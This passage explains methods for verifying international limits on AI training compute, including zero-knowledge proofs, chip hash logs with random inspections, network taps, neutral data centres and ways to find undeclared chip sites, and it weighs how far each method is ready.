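|---|---|---|
| Chips | The operations in their logs add up to the declared total | Whether the list includes every chip |
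| Program | This program turns the committed data into the committed weights | Whether the chips also ran something else |
| Data | The committed data leads to these weights | Whether the company used other data for another model |
| Weights | These weights produce a given answer or test score | Whether the company's customers are using the same weights |

### What zero-knowledge machine learning can prove

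*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents Kaizen, a system for proving that someone correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset. Most of the calculation in a deep neural network is matrix multiplication, and a proof lets a verifier check a product without repeating the multiplication.

Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a shortcut of this kind. Suppose the company claims that multiplying a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Once the company has committed to all three matrices, the proof system picks a random number z and checks a single equation:

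19 + 22z + 43z² + 50z³ = (1 + 3z²)(5 + 6z) + (2 + 4z²)(7 + 8z)

If z is 2, both sides equal 635. If z is drawn from a large enough range, a false product would almost certainly fail this check. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the number of conditions to prove falls from about a billion to about 2 million.

Generating proofs is still slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AI chips are designed for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs use exact arithmetic on much larger numbers. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value. One step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) produces about 2.9 terabytes of these values for a model with 7 billion weights, when the fine-tuning changes only a small add-on.

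The table gives the times developers reported for several systems. Most come from Xia and colleagues' survey, the Kaizen figure is from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), and the last row is from Wang. The hardware and settings differ, so the times are not directly comparable.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier | One training step | About 15 minutes |
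| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | Reading 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words | 803 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion weights | One fine-tuning step | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights | Main operations for testing a finished model on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| ZK-DeepSeek | 671 billion weights | One component, which encodes word positions | 19,275 seconds |

VeriLoRA's proofs take about a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning itself. Xia and colleagues measured a factor of 5,000 to 11,000 in their tests on a 7-billion-weight model. If a proof of full training took even a thousand times as long as the training, a 90-day run would need about 246 years of proving on the same chips.

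Proofs of inference may become practical sooner than proofs of training. One vendor says it can prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on a single processor, but Xia and colleagues note that this claim comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

zkLLMPoT avoids the cost of proving every training step. It instead shows that a committed model reaches a claimed result on inputs an auditor chooses, so the cost doesn't depend on how long training took. This could support a rule about what a model is able to do. It does not help with a limit on computation, because the company could have used any number of operations to reach that result.

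A valid proof may also show less than a verifier assumes. Xia and colleagues cite research in which a provider keeps a model's declared size but chooses weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof still verifies. They also found that their reworked version of zkLLM's public code did not tie the weight values to the claim, so it accepted a proof after someone had altered the weights. That is a software error, but a verifier who hadn't looked for it would have trusted the wrong model.

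### A different model and other chips

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a "deployment integrity gap". In its example, a bank proves that an approved model calculated a credit score correctly. The proof covers only the model the bank committed to, so the bank could be running a different one for its customers. The paper acknowledges that zero-knowledge auditing shifts trust without eliminating it.

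They suggest closing the gap with attestation of the running service, signed records of every model it loads, or a chain of hashes covering every question and answer. The hash chain would make it harder to give auditors one model and customers another, provided the auditors could compare it with answers customers received.

A training limit is harder to check because the forbidden model may have no customers. The company could train it on declared chips and leave it out of the records, or train it on chips the verifier doesn't know about. Records from the declared chips might reveal the first kind of cheating. No proof about declared chips can reveal the second, which is the same problem as the factory's unmetered chimney.

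### Chip logs and random inspections

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes tying the company's account to its chips. Large models do not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a part of the weights and updates it throughout training. In simplified form, the scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip hashes the weights in its memory and stores the hash. The company keeps the weights themselves.
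2. The company also keeps a transcript of each training run, with its settings, its data in order and copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners. They examine them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the company has to supply the matching weights and the transcript of the run that produced them.
5. The two sides check the transcript on a small computing cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection.

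The hash is a commitment made during the run, before the company knows which chips the inspectors will pick. If the inspectors' sample includes a chip used in a forbidden run, the company has to explain weights from that run.

The number of inspections depends on what share of the company's chips took part. Suppose it owns 100,000 chips and spreads 9.9 × 10^24 operations over a year, which takes 314 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed. A chip that stores a hash every ten days on average has about a 95% chance of storing at least one in a 30-day inspection period. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is therefore:

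q = (314 / 100,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.3%

After n inspections, the chance of having found at least one such chip is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Reaching 90% takes about 771 inspections a year. For a training run the size of GPT-3's, an AI model from 2020, it takes about 24,300 because far fewer chips take part. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, it takes only 60.

Shavit estimated that inspectors could find a training run of about 10^25 operations among 10 million fast chips by checking 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The calculation applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, because weights stored before a run reaches the limit are not evidence of a violation. A verifier can compensate by inspecting as if the limit were half as high.

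The scheme also assumes that inspectors can detect tampering. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's attestation, but expects most attacks to leave physical damage. The memory interposers described earlier weaken this assumption, because an owner can remove them before an inspection. Those attacks were on host processors, which Shavit suggests using for logging where an AI chip lacks the necessary security features.

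Some chips would also be exempt. Companies use the same hardware for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell which kind of work a chip is doing. The guarantee would therefore cover only the chips a company let the verifier monitor.

### Re-running parts of a training run

Checking a whole transcript by repeating the training would take as much computation as the original run. Shavit instead builds on a method called proof of learning. The verifier takes two saved copies of the weights, W₀ and Wₖ, that the company says are k training steps apart. The trusted cluster starts from W₀, repeats those k steps on the declared data, and gets W′ₖ. The segment passes if the distance between Wₖ and W′ₖ is less than a small tolerance ε.

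The tolerance is necessary because AI chips do not produce exactly the same result each time. It also makes cheating easier, and researchers have constructed false transcripts that passed the original version of the test. Shavit's problem is harder than the one that method was meant to solve, because the company knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing power to produce a false one than it used for the real run.

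Committing to the data and settings before training begins would help, because the company doesn't yet know what weights the run will produce or when a chip will store a hash, so it can't design a false transcript to match them. Committing early is difficult for reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task, so much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way.

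*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds ways to check which data a model was trained on. One requires the company to commit in advance to the run's random seed. Another relies on the fact that a model temporarily fits an example unusually well just after training on it. If the company says it trained on a certain book between saving two copies of the weights, the second copy should predict the book's text better than a model that had not just seen it.

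In experiments, the procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all the published attacks on proof of learning. However, a company trying to evade a treaty would look for a new attack. The book test also covers only examples the verifier has. To find data missing from the transcript, the verifier has to re-run the segment and check whether the resulting weights differ by more than the tolerance. A small amount of forbidden data might not change the weights that much.

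### Recording the traffic between chips

A verifier that does not trust the chips can record the data passing between them with a network tap, a separate device on the cables that copies or hashes the traffic. The online proposal *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* makes taps its default source of evidence. The company first commits to the records, then the verifier picks some at random and checks them on isolated computers. Zero-knowledge proofs are the proposal's fallback if they mature.

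Committing to everything and checking only a sample adds far less overhead than proving everything. Xia and colleagues describe a system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and re-runs randomly chosen parts in protected hardware. It added 11% to 36% overhead to training, compared with a factor of a thousand for the proofs above. It also had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples with a 14-billion-weight model, so a long run would need a very large archive.

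No such tap is ready for a large training site. Xia and colleagues know of no published design that makes these commitments as the data crosses the network, and engineers still have to show that a tap can keep up with the chips. Every relevant cable would need a tap, so inspectors would have to compare the wiring with the company's plans.

Traffic between chips may help a verifier tell training from inference without learning what the chips are calculating. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange updates constantly, while inference needs much less communication between them. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference is naturally compartmentalized and that frontier training (training the most advanced models) cannot be. Its protocols would check a data centre for compartmentalization without making the developer reveal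 confidential information.

### A neutral data centre and "the correct data"

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, describes a scheme that uses verification hardware in data centres and a separate, neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The hardware makes commitments during the original run. Later, the company brings its data and model to the neutral site, where a program compares them with the commitments and tests whether the data and model obey the rule. Only the result leaves the site.

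The arrangement can also keep the verifier's test secret. A test of whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information, and a company that saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, cites a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined as evidence that some of this already works. The participants inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing that data to each other. Harack believes they could use this approach at scale today.

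The demonstration is good evidence that a company and a government body can agree on a program and keep their inputs private. Harack's account includes no attempt to cheat by supplying the wrong model, no check on how much computing power was used to train the model, and no search for undeclared chips. These are the main difficulties in checking compliance with a training limit.

Harack says of such methods that the verifying party "can be certain that the correct code was run against the correct data". The claim about code is reasonable if the hardware is secure, because attestation can identify the program. The claim about data depends on what "correct" means. A commitment made beforehand can show that the code ran on the data the parties agreed to use, but privacy-preserving computation alone does not show that this data actually trained the model.

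He partly concedes this in his caveats. He considers current confidential computing, which uses protected areas in chips, probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, and he would not count on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. His longer-term design adds commitments made during the original run, so that the neutral data centre can check whether the company has supplied the true data. Those commitments would be unnecessary if the verifier could be certain about the data without them.

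Cryptographic commitments give certainty only about runs on hardware that makes them. Harack suggests that developers could show that their training data contains no dangerous knowledge. A neutral data centre could search the committed data for such knowledge, but a model trained on hardware that makes no commitments would leave it nothing to check.

### Counting the operations of 10,000 chips

Suppose the company declares one site with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. It says the chips averaged 40% of that speed during a single 90-day run. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is:

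10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

This is well below the limit of 5 × 10^25. If the verifier's meters could be wrong by 5%, the company could hide about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. Those operations would not take the declared model over the limit, but they are about five times the number used to train GPT-3.

The average speed matters much more. At full speed, the site could perform 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so the run would cross the limit if the chips averaged about 64% of full speed instead of the declared 40%. A power meter might show that the chips were working harder than declared, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting a site's best possible efficiency and its power use as an unsolved problem. A cautious verifier could ignore the declared speed and limit the number of chips. A site with 6,400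 chips could not reach 5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days even at full speed.

The verifier can test the log by sampling. The company divides it into short segments and commits to all of them, and the verifier then chooses some at random to re-run. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks will find at least one with a probability of:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This assumes that the re-run always detects a false segment, which the tolerance makes uncertain. The company could also falsify fewer segments. If only 0.1% were false, 300 checks would have about a 26% chance of finding at least one, and the verifier would need about 3,000 checks to raise that chance back to 95%.

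If the company has a second, undeclared site, the log contains no segments from it. All 300 checks can pass while 10,000 unlisted chips train a forbidden model, and checking every segment would not reveal them.

### Finding undeclared sites

Running at 40% of full speed, about 4,000 of these chips could reach the limit in a year. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, gave a median estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled to China in 2024. If those chips were equally fast, they would be enough for 35 sites of 4,000 chips each.

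One way to find hidden sites is to count chips at the factories that make them. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world that could make sufficiently advanced chips. Monitors could record each factory's output and follow the chips to their owners, who would have to report any sale or loss. But manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and governments might not be able to locate many of them. Location checks would help find newer chips that respond to them, but not chips that a smuggler has disconnected.

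Baker and colleagues, in a working paper for the research organisation RAND, divide verification into four tasks. For declared computing, the verifier has to confirm that models and their outputs came about as claimed, and that they have the required properties. It also has to account for all the computing at known data centres and establish that there are no hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence:

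| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Detailed records of each chip's work | Suppliers and owners may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | An outside estimate of total computing | Methods for interpreting the readings are unfinished |
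| Whistleblowers | Reports from people who know of a violation | Loyal accomplices may stay silent |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information the inspected state did not choose to provide | Other countries may be unable to check it |

They argue that each layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. This is hard to accept for the first three layers when a site is hidden, unless the layer also includes a way to find the site, because a hidden site would have no tap to read.

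The last three layers don't depend on knowing where the site is. Somebody has to buy the chips, connect the power and maintain the building. If 200 people knew about a hidden site and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. With 20 people, it would be about 18%. The 1% figure is invented, and a state that picked loyal staff and threatened their families could make the real one much lower. But it is hard to limit knowledge of a large training run to a very small group.

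Interviews are more useful when the verifier can compare them with other evidence. An engineer who says that a site closed in March will have trouble explaining a delivery of cooling equipment there in June. Intelligence agencies can look for such deliveries without the inspected state's permission, although they may be unwilling to show other governments how they found them.

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and that states could abuse improved lie detection. They favour whistleblower programmes with a narrow scope and confidential reporting. They would also limit verification to computing that uses thousands of chips for months, so people's own computers wouldn't be monitored.

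### Readiness, pilots and agreements

Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that states could verify rules for AI in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge verification of the most advanced training is possible. According to Xia and colleagues, their plan includes real-time commitments and observation of network traffic, so it doesn't rely on proofs alone. It lists fast enough network taps as an open problem.

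Baker and colleagues also think states could eventually become confident in verification, but they expect that cheats will be able to get around the chip-based and external technical layers until there is substantial further research. Many of the devices either do not exist yet or have not been tested against a serious attack. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their effectiveness is unclear.

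Much of the disagreement comes from what each side wants to verify. A company showing a regulator how its model performs on an agreed test could probably use existing confidential computing, as in the demonstration with Anthropic. A government that suspects a rival of secretly training a military model would need secure commitments on every declared chip and a credible search for hidden sites. The cautious view is better supported for that purpose, since no demonstration has combined such commitments with such a search.

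Agreements are no further along. In April 2026, Harack still discussed an oversight treaty between the United States and China as a possibility. Two months later, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that no technical method for verifying training existed to support current rules.

Companies could begin testing the methods without waiting for a treaty. Shavit suggests that they publish hashes of their training transcripts, help to check one another's, and let inspectors practise on chips in working data centres. This would give governments a better idea of what inspections cost and how often an honestly reported training run fails the checks. They would need to know that failure rate before accusing anyone of cheating. As Shavit acknowledges, these trials wouldn't show that a company had trained no other models.
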